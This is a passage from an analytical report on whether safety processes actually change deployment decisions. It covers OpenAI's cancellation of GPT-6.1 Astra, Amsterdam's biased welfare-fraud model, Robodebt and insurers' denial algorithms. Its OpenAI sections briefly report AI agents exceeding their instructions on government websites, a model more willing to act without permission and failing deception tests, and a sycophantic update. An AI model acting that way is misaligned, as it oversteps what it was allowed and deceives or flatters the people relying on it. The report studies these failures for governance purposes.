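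However, a company also has to decide which results count. In April 2025 OpenAI mostly used deception tests to track progress, but in September 2026 a bad result on them helped stop a release. OpenAI had promised this after withdrawing the sycophantic update. The promise may therefore have come to influence its decisions over time, which would be a case of recoupling.

The recent scandals are an equally plausible explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. Hours later, it paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It confirmed the cancellation three days after that, on the eve of a meeting between AI executives and President Donald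 Trump (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

The model's readiness to act without permission was the kind of behavior that had just embarrassed OpenAI. Another incident after the launch would have been much harder to excuse, so the same test results posed a greater risk to the company in September than they would have a year earlier. OpenAI could also gain legitimacy by announcing that it had held a model back. Jain's interview with the Journal suggests that the company was willing to publicize the decision, though this does not mean it canceled the model for the publicity. Political pressure was mixed, as lawmakers and technical experts wanted AI companies to slow down, while Trump said that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

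New internal rules probably mattered too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the scandal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, gives two reasons for better security, monitoring and alignment research: the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra did reach that level, making it the company's first model to receive the rating.

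OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. Jain's stated reason was that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Critical rating alone can't explain the cancellation, because it concerned Astra's ability to find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI responded to it by requiring stronger safeguards for the release. OpenAI did not present the cancellation as a legal requirement.

OpenAI may also have lost fairly little by canceling GPT-6.1 Astra. The model already had a predecessor, and OpenAI said it would work on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. But a small loss can't fully explain the decision, since OpenAI released the April 2025 update when it could have delayed it just as easily. It had expected that update to be so subtle that it did not announce it in advance.

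Most likely, the test results gave OpenAI a specific reason to stop, and the scandals made that reason riskier to ignore. Knowing when the company set its standards for deception and unauthorized action would help show how much each mattered. If it set them before the July breach, that would suggest its 2025 promise mattered more, whereas setting or tightening them afterwards would point to the breach. Outsiders will learn more the next time OpenAI gets a similar result while its agents are not in the news.

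### What leaks and company statements reveal about motive

Nearly all the evidence on these decisions comes from unnamed staff, leaked messages or OpenAI itself. Staff are more likely to leak a warning that executives rejected than one they accepted. If staff raised 50 warnings in a year, executives resolved 45 and rejected five, and staff leaked two of those five, the public would see two warnings, both rejected, although executives rejected only 10 percent. Fear of losing their jobs also stops staff from leaking some rejected warnings, which makes rejection look less common. Without knowing the total number of warnings, nobody can calculate how often OpenAI overrides its staff.

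Readers can't check whether an unnamed employee knows exactly what happened, saw only part of it, or holds a grudge. Messages that reporters have seen are better evidence than recollections. The executives' emails from 2026 establish that the schedule mattered, but not that executives would have kept to it despite a stronger warning, such as a measured failure like that of GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI knows much more than any leaker but chooses what to publish. It can admit a gap in its tests without disclosing what executives said about revenue or competitors. Outsiders don't have an internal record of these decisions like the one the Robodebt inquiry obtained. The state investigations of the breach could produce such a record, since several attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents.

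### A dissolved team and three dismissals

OpenAI reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and moved its duties to other groups. This still needs confirmation, because OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* is an AI-generated summary of press coverage, and the OECD cautions that such entries do not represent its official views. The summary links the change to plans to sell shares to the public but offers no evidence that those plans were the reason.

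Even if the report is accurate, moving safety work into other groups can either weaken it or bring it closer to the people who build the models. OpenAI was still applying its framework in September, when it rated Astra's cybersecurity abilities, and it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra later that month. The reorganization evidently did not end safety testing or its influence on releases, though it may have left nobody working mainly on catastrophic risk.

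Around early October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the breach independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

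OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific violations.

The three disputed this in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story about model designs that would be harder to monitor, and they gave their own version of each case:

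- Korbak said that OpenAI had told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. The letter argues that he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing during the investigation.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and asked for its removal when she no longer needed it, but the IT department failed to remove it. The letter says that she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported this within minutes.
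- Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep models' behavior possible to monitor. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and believed that senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

Balesni concluded that OpenAI had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". The letter is weaker evidence for that motive than for the events it describes. It confirms that Wang opened a sensitive email and that Balesni shared material outside the company, so the disagreement is partly about whether these acts broke the rules at the time. Dated copies of the written policies could help settle that question. It would also matter whether OpenAI had punished employees who handled information in similar ways but did not work on safety. Secrecy rules have legitimate purposes, especially during a security investigation,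 and safety staff can break them too.

The dismissals could discourage warnings even if OpenAI was right about the violations. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure which contacts with outside experts are safe. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former coworkers had become afraid to speak, and asked the company for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations. But they have a stake in the dispute, and a drop in warnings would be hard to see from outside.

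They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. The company did not end the work. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes procedures for settling disputes, talking to employees and publishing results. Its value will depend on whether the assessors can see internal warnings like the two employees' emails and publish findings that OpenAI would rather keep private.

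## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model, stopped after its own pilot

OpenAI has published little to explain why it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Amsterdam disclosed much more about Smart Check, a machine-learning model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. The city began designing it in 2019, tried it on real applicants in 2023, and dropped it that November after poor results. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, requested documents and code in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. Lighthouse examined the model with two partners, and the findings appeared in June 2025 in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of an MIT Technology Review article, and in Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025).

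### What the city wanted

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon the applicant, and in some cases visit the applicant's home unannounced. Payment may be delayed during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy advisor for the city, told the reporters that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

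The city intended Smart Check to take over caseworkers' initial review of applications. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform its caseworkers. One internal document projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 people spared from debt collection. According to Trouw, the city cared more about keeping people out of debt than about catching as many fraudsters as possible. The two aims largely overlap, because preventing a wrongful payment also spares the recipient from having to repay it.

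Officials had the childcare benefits scandal in mind. Over six years, the Dutch government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. In 2019 the public learned that the government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles. The accusations put families in debt, and the government resigned in 2021. Software was only part of the cause. *Fair decision making in justice with AI*, from the Dutch research institute TNO, attributes the scandal to blind adherence to the tax authority's strict rules.

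In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch national system for detecting possible welfare fraud, violated the right to private life (*Applied and Filtered*, 2026). Civil rights organizations had brought the case (*The Fall of an Algorithm*, 2024).

### How the model scored an application

Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefits, and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality, and age. They also tried to avoid inputs such as postal codes, which can indirectly reveal a person's ethnic background.

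The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns how each input affects the risk and adds up the effects. Staff can therefore see how much an applicant's assets, for example, contributed to the score. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the public Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

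The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could reproduce any prejudice in the investigators' judgments. The files were also unrepresentative, since more than half were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

A hypothetical example shows why the second weakness matters. Suppose a model flags 70 percent of the applications that need investigating and 26 percent of those that don't. If half of 1,000 applications need investigating, it flags 350 correctly and 130 wrongly. If only 70 of the 1,000 do, it flags 49 correctly and 242 wrongly. A model that looks efficient on old case files can therefore create a lot of needless work for investigators.

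### Bias in the first version

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on about a year of recent applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

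Whether a model counts as biased depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports calculated four for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

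The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last, where flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Equality on that measure can still leave blameless people with unequal chances. The measures are related as follows:

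false positive share = chance of a flag for a blameless applicant × share of applicants who are blameless

The figures imply that 53 percent of the Dutch applicants and 40 percent of the others needed no investigation. If the city had reached the point where it wrongly flagged 14 percent of all applicants in each group, a Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would have had a 26 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 35 percent for a non-Dutch applicant who needed none. The city's choice was defensible, but it involved a value judgment that testing could not settle.

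The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which New York's hiring law does not require of employers. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens.

### How the city reweighted the data

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if they could not correct the bias. They changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among cases that had not needed it, they did the reverse.

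Suppose the files contain 100 people from each group, and 40 of the Western people and 60 of the non-Western people needed investigation. The team would multiply the weight of each of those 40 cases by 50/40, or 1.25, and each of those 60 by 50/60, or about 0.83, so that both groups count as if 50 people had needed investigation. Inputs that happen to distinguish the groups would then be less useful to the model.

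After reweighting, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality, and the correction widened the gap in the share of mistaken flags. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, whom the first version had already treated worse than other people.

### What the live pilot showed

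The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. The Algorithm Register dates the pilot to April through July, while Lighthouse Reports dates it to June through August.

The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city wanted fewer investigations. It was no better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias also returned, but against different people. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens were more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. Caseworkers had also treated these groups worse.

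Sources disagree on how directly the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare it only with earlier figures. If so, a change in who applied could explain part of the difference in results.

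The evidence of bias against women may also be weaker than it sounds. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men. A rate 22 percent higher for women would mean 146 wrongly flagged women and 120 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 8 percent of the time. The city did not treat this kind of doubt as a reason to continue. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

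Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have reduced the number of flags by raising the 0.56 threshold. The new bias is harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected when the city ran the model on a different mix of applicants, but that does not obviously explain the result for women, since the team had not adjusted for sex.

The city's Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, contains none of this. It marks the model as out of use but still lists better accuracy than staff and more equal treatment among its advantages.

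### Why the results could end the project

De Koning and others on the project did not think the results were necessarily a reason to abandon it, and they wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing. But Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the city council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. The staff and the politician drew different conclusions from the same results, so the decision was not based on the evidence alone.

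The pilot was still necessary. Before it, the reweighted model had passed its main tests, and the city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project. Without the pilot, the city's own evidence would have supported full use. Because the pilot came first, withdrawal was also cheap. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, a total of less than three months of the projected savings. It had not yet reorganized its welfare offices around the model or included the projected savings in its budget, as Australia had with Robodebt.

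It also helped that the city had decided in advance to judge the pilot on bias and on performance compared with caseworkers, so staff could not easily present some other benefit as success. These criteria were looser than a formal stopping rule. Neither seems to have had a numerical pass mark, which left room to argue that the problems were fixable.

The people the model would affect had less influence on the decision. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in the fall of 2021. Its objections led the city to use fewer inputs and drop age. In March 2022 the council wrote to the city asking it to end the experiment altogether, but the council had no power to prevent the pilot, and the city went ahead. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, a city guide, later credited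 the council with "valuable input" but omitted its request to stop.

Groot Wassink's explanation suggests that political accountability was a motive. He told the city council that if a pilot had shown enormous bias, "I would have found it very difficult to justify", and that other parties would rightly have criticized him. The childcare scandal made that criticism easy to foresee. But the memory of the scandal did not lead to careful testing everywhere. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients with a model that used 315 inputs, including age, gender and language skills, according to Lighthouse Reports (2023). The city later told the newsroom that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

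Amsterdam's leaders were also under closer scrutiny than usual. Reporters had requested the code before the pilot began, and in October 2023 the regional court of audit sent the city a draft report on its algorithms. The city's reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), promised that high-risk algorithms would go to the city's executive for approval. It did not mention Smart Check, but Groot Wassink made his announcement less than two months later. An official who expects outsiders to see the results has a reputational reason to act on them, so here an organizational motive and the safety evidence favored the same decision.

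The pilot and a politician willing to take the blame were probably the conditions that mattered most. Without the pilot there would have been no bad result, and the staff might have kept testing if someone like Groot Wassink had not been there. One case cannot confirm this, because all the conditions were present together.

Amsterdam also never had to choose between fairness and savings. Smart Check led to more investigations without finding more errors, so it was unlikely to save €2.4 million a year, and the city gave up little by stopping it. The decision would be much stronger evidence of how the city weighed fairness against cost if the model had saved the money while wrongly flagging more women.

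One case also cannot show how often pilots change decisions. *Applied and Filtered* notes that independent evaluations of deployed public-sector systems are scarce. A city that tests carefully is probably also more willing to open its files. Even in Amsterdam, privacy law prevented the reporters from seeing individual records, so the city ran their tests and sent back totals. It could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

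### Should it have started, and should it have stopped?

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, thought no technical fix could justify the project. In a letter to officials, he argued that equal treatment of migrants overall could hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain neighborhoods. The side effect on parents supports this concern, since correcting for one group had worsened the results for another. De Zwart also questioned whether a city may use data on past behavior to judge what its citizens will do. That objection only partly fits Smart Check, because the model looked for errors in applications people had already submitted, though it singled out applicants for resembling others whom the city had investigated.

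The Participation Council called the model disproportionate because only around 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. At that rate, the 1,600 in the pilot would have included about 48. But caseworkers already screened every application, so the low fraud rate is also an argument against the older process. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, accepted this and said the council had always considered that process discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and the distrust that recipients face. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, raised the possibility of spending the money on more staff to contact people personally. IJmker had learned of Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, and the city had informed council members without asking them to vote.

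Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found the decision to stop unsatisfying for a different reason. Stopping returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. Their point is a strong reply to anyone who treats the old process as neutral, but a weaker argument for continuing the pilot, because the model had shown no advantage over caseworkers that would justify another year of trials on people who needed money to live on. The city could have kept testing without that risk by scoring applications without showing investigators the results.

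Bodaar said in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. The city had promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times.

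## What the cases share and where they differ

Amsterdam tested its model before it depended on the savings and stopped when the results were bad. Few of the other organizations did both. The comparison below leaves out the experiments with Italian and European firms because they recorded plans rather than decisions about a particular system.

| Case | Motive | Safety process | Evidence at the time | Who held it | What exposed the gap, and how soon |
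|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's AI scribes | Relief for doctors; local business | Points-based scoring of vendors | Apparently, faulty test transcripts; vendors' unverified security claims | Supply Ontario | Provincial audit in May 2026, after vendors had won approval |
| Robodebt | Budget savings | Legal advice, budget checklist, pilot | Legal warnings; 95% of averaged debts differed from manual ones | Two departments, but not the cabinet committee | Press reports within two years of approval, court cases after four, a public inquiry's report after eight |
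| UnitedHealth's nH Predict | Lower spending on care after a hospital stay | A doctor must sign each denial | Staff targets; successful appeals | The insurer | Internal documents that reached reporters about three years after it bought naviHealth |
| Cigna's PxDx | Cheaper denials | A doctor must sign each denial | Patient files that nobody opened | Cigna | Press investigation, at least eight years after the system came into use |
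| New York employers | Mostly unknown; some may have feared lawsuits | Yearly bias audit | Impact ratios, often from incomplete data | Employers, vendors, auditors | Student researchers within four months of enforcement; state audit after 29 months |
| US federal agencies | Efficiency | Minimum practices for high-impact AI | Often none reported | Agencies and vendors | Yearly inventories and inspectors general |
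| Anthropic's policy change, 2026 | Keeping up with rivals | Capability thresholds and tests | A model close to a threshold | Anthropic | Its own publications, within two weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, 2025 | Unclear; possibly popularity | Automated tests, expert testers, user trial | Testers' unease | OpenAI | The model's behavior, within days |
| OpenAI's tests of new models, 2026 | Release schedule | Monitoring during tests | Two employees' warning | Top executives | A breach months later, then leaked emails |
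| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Planned October release | Tests for deception and unauthorized action | Worse results than its predecessor | OpenAI | No gap: OpenAI canceled the release |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Savings and fairness | Live pilot | Bias; no better than caseworkers | The city | No gap: the city stopped within months of the pilot |

How long a gap stayed hidden depended largely on what one affected person could see. ChatGPT's flattery showed up in ordinary conversations, and OpenAI recognized it within two days. Someone with a false Robodebt debt or an unpaid Cigna claim saw a single mistake and couldn't tell that the same procedure had produced thousands. Finding the pattern required someone who could examine many cases together.

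### Where the reviews lost their force

Reviewers often depended on the people they reviewed. The lawyer who softened the advice on Robodebt did so under pressure from a colleague. Cigna's doctors worked for the company that saved money when they signed denials. In US agencies, the chief AI officer oversees the safety rules and is also responsible for promoting adoption.

*Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes a similar situation, based on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. These staff could usually measure a problem, but the product team decided whether to fix it, so even a thorough review could change nothing. One scientist, whose company had AI ethics guidelines and a formal release procedure, recalled being told three months before a major launch, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Some interviewees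 thought product managers should make the final decision because they must also consider cost and usefulness.

Organizations also decide for themselves whether a rule applies, as New York employers do with hiring tools, federal agencies with high-impact AI, and Anthropic with its capability thresholds. They know their own systems best, but they face extra work or delay if they decide that the rule applies, and outsiders usually need internal documents to dispute a decision that it doesn't.

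In several cases, a deadline or an expected saving took priority over testing. Australia put Robodebt's savings in the budget before anyone had properly tested the scheme, and OpenAI's executives gave the release schedule as their reason for not slowing the tests. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) reports the same pressure in 25 interviews, mostly with people who worked on responsible AI at technology companies. One recalled that product teams were friendly but would say, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection meant redoing work. Reviews at the design stage went better because the team could still change its plans easily.

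Many organizations measured success by use or savings. OpenAI judged its GPT-4o update partly by thumbs-up ratings, and UnitedHealth judged coordinators by how closely patients' stays matched a forecast. An intern told Ali and colleagues about a team's attempt to justify slowing down parts of a platform that earned money from engagement. The team had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and the intern never saw evidence that concrete.

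### Ignored evidence and missing evidence

Robodebt, which went ahead despite legal advice, is the clearest case of an overridden warning. OpenAI, where two employees raised a warning, is a less certain one. Cigna's doctors had no warning to override because they never opened the files. Ontario accepted vendors' claims about security, and many federal agencies reported no assessment of potential impacts.

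Overrides are probably overrepresented among known cases, since a rejected warning is more likely to leave a document behind than a test that nobody ran. Interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues suggest that overrides also happen outside famous scandals. Some interviewees said their companies had known before release about problems with generative AI that later dominated the news, and had not made fixing them a priority.

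Public and private bodies differ most in how outsiders learn what happened. A royal commission obtained the drafts and emails behind Robodebt, and Amsterdam handed over its code on request. The evidence about UnitedHealth and OpenAI came largely from leaks, lawsuits and the companies' own statements. Robodebt looks more deliberate than the private cases partly because many more of its documents are public.

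The motives are fairly similar, even though an insurer keeps what it saves and a government department does not. Abandoning Robodebt would have left a gap in Australia's budget, much as canceling a product leaves a company short of expected revenue.

Public ownership does not make a safety process effective either. *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector* (Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies, including one of Robodebt. It found that audits supported accountability where regulation was strong and agencies had enough capacity. In fragmented organizations, audits let outsiders see more but didn't make anyone answerable. Impact assessments tended to help during design but lose their effect later, as staff put documentation ahead of action.

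Across the 21 studies, Gagua and colleagues recorded 26 intended gains in transparency, 14 intended gains in accountability, and 28 unintended failures of accountability. These figures count findings in studies, nine of them Scandinavian, and don't measure how often public agencies fail. They do suggest that making a system transparent is easier than holding someone accountable for it.

### How scandals distort the picture

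Most of these cases became public because something went wrong. As an invented example, suppose the safety process could not affect the decision in 100 of 1,000 deployments. If journalists, auditors and courts examine 20 percent of those 100 but only 1 percent of the other 900, the public knows about 29 deployments. The process was powerless in 20 of those 29, or 69 percent, compared with 10 percent of all deployments.

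The cases share fixed launch dates and reviewers who were not independent, but these features may be just as common in deployments that turned out well. Studies that start from a profession or an industry, rather than from a scandal, can partly check this.

The interview studies also have selection problems. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many declined, some because of nondisclosure agreements. The people who did not take part may have had worse experiences to report, or they may only have had stricter employers. Ethics staff also know more about their rejected recommendations than about the commercial reasons for rejecting them. Four of the interviews were with people outside responsible AI. One of them, a director, had never felt a need to consult the company's fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticized racial bias in the algorithms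 used in the director's part of the business.

Even so, the ethics work in these studies sometimes had real effects. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff could get products changed by finding allies and presenting their concerns as matters of product quality. Success depended on who was on the product team, and reorganizations could undo it; one intern had three bosses in three months. At the more advanced companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, products went through several reviews and teams had to make essential changes before release. Senior leaders sometimes questioned whether a team had chosen flattering data. Legal arguments were the most effective, since a lawyer who said that regulation required a change could overrule unwilling executives.

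However, many of the staff in that study had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions, so they can reliably report what they recommended but are less able to judge whether different evidence would have changed the outcome.

*Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (Horneber, 2025), a review of earlier research, concludes that both kinds of decoupling (policies that aren't carried out, and policies that are carried out but miss their goals) can explain why many organizations struggle to put responsible AI into effect. Horneber interpreted the research through institutional theory, so the review shows that the theory fits the evidence but doesn't test it against the alternatives.

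*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the widest review, covering 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. More than 120 of them, about three-quarters, reported that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other development work. The share of companies that do this could be different, since researchers may choose to study places where they expect trouble.

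Deng and colleagues also report progress. In early studies, developers often discovered bias by chance or tested for it only after a public incident. Since 2023, researchers have more often found routine tests, specialist jobs, and performance goals that reward good documentation. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a broad shift toward taking AI ethics seriously. Interviewing the same people twice gives better evidence of change than comparing two different samples, though it still relies on self-reports.

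It is harder to establish whether the new jobs and tests change decisions. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 of the 161 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. Few focused on generative AI. Deng and colleagues call for research inside frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and warn that specialist roles and review committees can themselves become symbolic.

The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) found a similar pattern, in less detail, across a much larger sample of almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. Many were experimenting with AI faster than they were setting up accountability and oversight, while some had created responsible AI roles and involved their boards. Counts of roles and policies can't show whether those roles and policies ever stopped anything.

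Judging by the wider samples, launch pressure and weak reviewers are unlikely to be limited to scandals. It is still unknown how often they make a safety process powerless.

### Incompetence, optimism or a reasonable trade-off

An organization can have a motive to ignore a danger and still have missed it honestly, so the motive alone doesn't prove that it knew. One example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The official report found production pressure, broken rules and a cover-up, which suggested that managers had knowingly taken the risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years on the case and concluded that the cause was a mistake, not misconduct. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) explains that NASA's structure, culture and history had made departures from the rules seem normal.

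Vaughan also cites an analysis of 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies, in which only two showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits. Seventeen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they make deliberate calculation a poor default assumption. Part of Robodebt fits Vaughan's account. Compliance officials testified that their department had "always" averaged incomes, so the practice may have seemed ordinary to them even on a vastly larger scale.

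Incompetence should produce mistakes in both directions. If an organization makes five independent mistakes, each equally likely to help or hinder approval, the chance that all five help is

(1/2)⁵ ≈ 3 percent

A string of errors that all favor approval is a reason to look for an explanation other than honest mistakes, even though honest mistakes are seldom independent. One misreading of a law can cause several others.

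Optimism is harder to rule out because it also favors approval, leading people to understate costs and exaggerate benefits just as deception does. Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo (2009), in *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, suggest that honest error is more likely when people rarely face similar decisions or get clear feedback, while deception is more likely when those who propose a project benefit from its approval and know more than those who approve it.

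Rail and road projects show how funding incentives can distort forecasts. Rail projects typically compete for grants, so their promoters gain by making them look good, while road projects usually draw on money already set aside for roads. On average, forecasts underestimate costs by about twice as much for rail projects as for road projects. In a study of 234 projects, deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of error for 25 percent of the rail projects and none of the road projects. Planners also have more experience with roads, so incentives may not explain the whole difference.

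Inexperience alone can cause large forecasting errors. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compare ordinary chemical plants with plants that use new processes. The same companies build both and have similar incentives, but their forecasts for the new kind are worse. In a study of 44 new-process plants, costs were more than twice the first estimates.

By this reasoning, honest optimism is more plausible for a new AI model than for nH Predict, because a new model may behave in ways its developer has never seen. NaviHealth handled many similar patients and could soon see how long they stayed and whether they won their appeals. Robodebt was new at its scale, but officials never properly evaluated the early feedback from its pilot.

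A reasonable trade-off should leave a different record, showing that someone estimated the likely harm before the decision, compared it with the benefit and explained why the benefit was worth it. OpenAI came fairly close with its 2025 update, but it had no test for sycophancy and so could not estimate the harm. Its decision therefore looks more like a misjudgment than a deliberate sacrifice of safety.

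The most useful documents for separating these explanations date from before the decision and identify who received them. Successive drafts are especially useful. In Robodebt, the legal warning in the minister's brief was missing from the cabinet proposal, and neither optimism about the savings nor a considered trade-off explains the omission.

Official justifications are weaker evidence. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), some regulatory frameworks now require companies to give their reasons for deploying a system. These written reasons help if they contain estimates that someone can check later. But Vaughan cites research suggesting that people often construct a rational account of a decision after making it. Where nobody estimated the harm, the documents may be equally consistent with carelessness, optimism and a wish not to know.

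### Signs an outsider can look for

None of the following signs proves that a safety process is powerless, and each has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Case | Likely false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| No result can disqualify the system | Ontario's scribe scoring; New York's bias audits | Another law or regulator may set a minimum standard |
| The organization counts the savings before it finishes testing | Robodebt | Almost every project has a budget forecast, and some organizations do revise theirs |
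| It relabels a system near a deadline, or drops a threshold after a close call | The Energy Department's Copilot products; Anthropic's research threshold | The first label may have been too cautious, or the threshold badly drafted |
| Reviewers decide faster than they could read | Cigna's 1.2-second reviews | Staff may have checked a batch of identical cases beforehand |
| Few people appeal, but most of them win | Medicare Advantage denials | People with strong cases appeal more often and may add new evidence |
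| It answers critics by citing a review that relied on its own assurances | The Ombudsman's report on Robodebt | The assurances may be true, and the reviewer may have checked them without saying so |
| It describes benefits but leaves questions about harm blank | The 2025 federal inventory | Staff may have done the work without recording it, as is possible at the Department of Veterans Affairs |
| Safety staff resign and criticize it publicly | OpenAI in 2024 | They may know only part of the story or have a personal dispute |

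A sign is useful only if it is more common where the process is powerless than where it works. Suppose again that 100 of 1,000 deployments have a powerless process, and that a sign appears in 60 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. It will appear in 60 of the 100 and 180 of the 900, so three out of four deployments that show it will have a process that works. If a second sign is equally informative and independent of the first, both will appear in 36 deployments of each kind, and half of the deployments that show both will have a process that works. In practice, signs often share a cause, such as a deadline that leads to both hurried reviews and blank forms, so a second sign usually reduces false alarms by less than this.

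Outsiders can also ask who has the power to stop a deployment. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) calls for distinguishing between stopping a system and recommending a stop, and for naming whoever is responsible for going ahead despite a serious warning. Its model is a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. At OpenAI, according to the company's framework as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, a safety group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or an appointee of the chief executive makes the final decision.

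This sign can mislead in both directions. OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra even though its framework gave the safety group only an advisory role. A veto does little good if the person who holds it no longer sees the danger. In Vaughan's account of Challenger, for example, NASA had come to accept the risk as normal.

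## Rules that could detect or change such decisions

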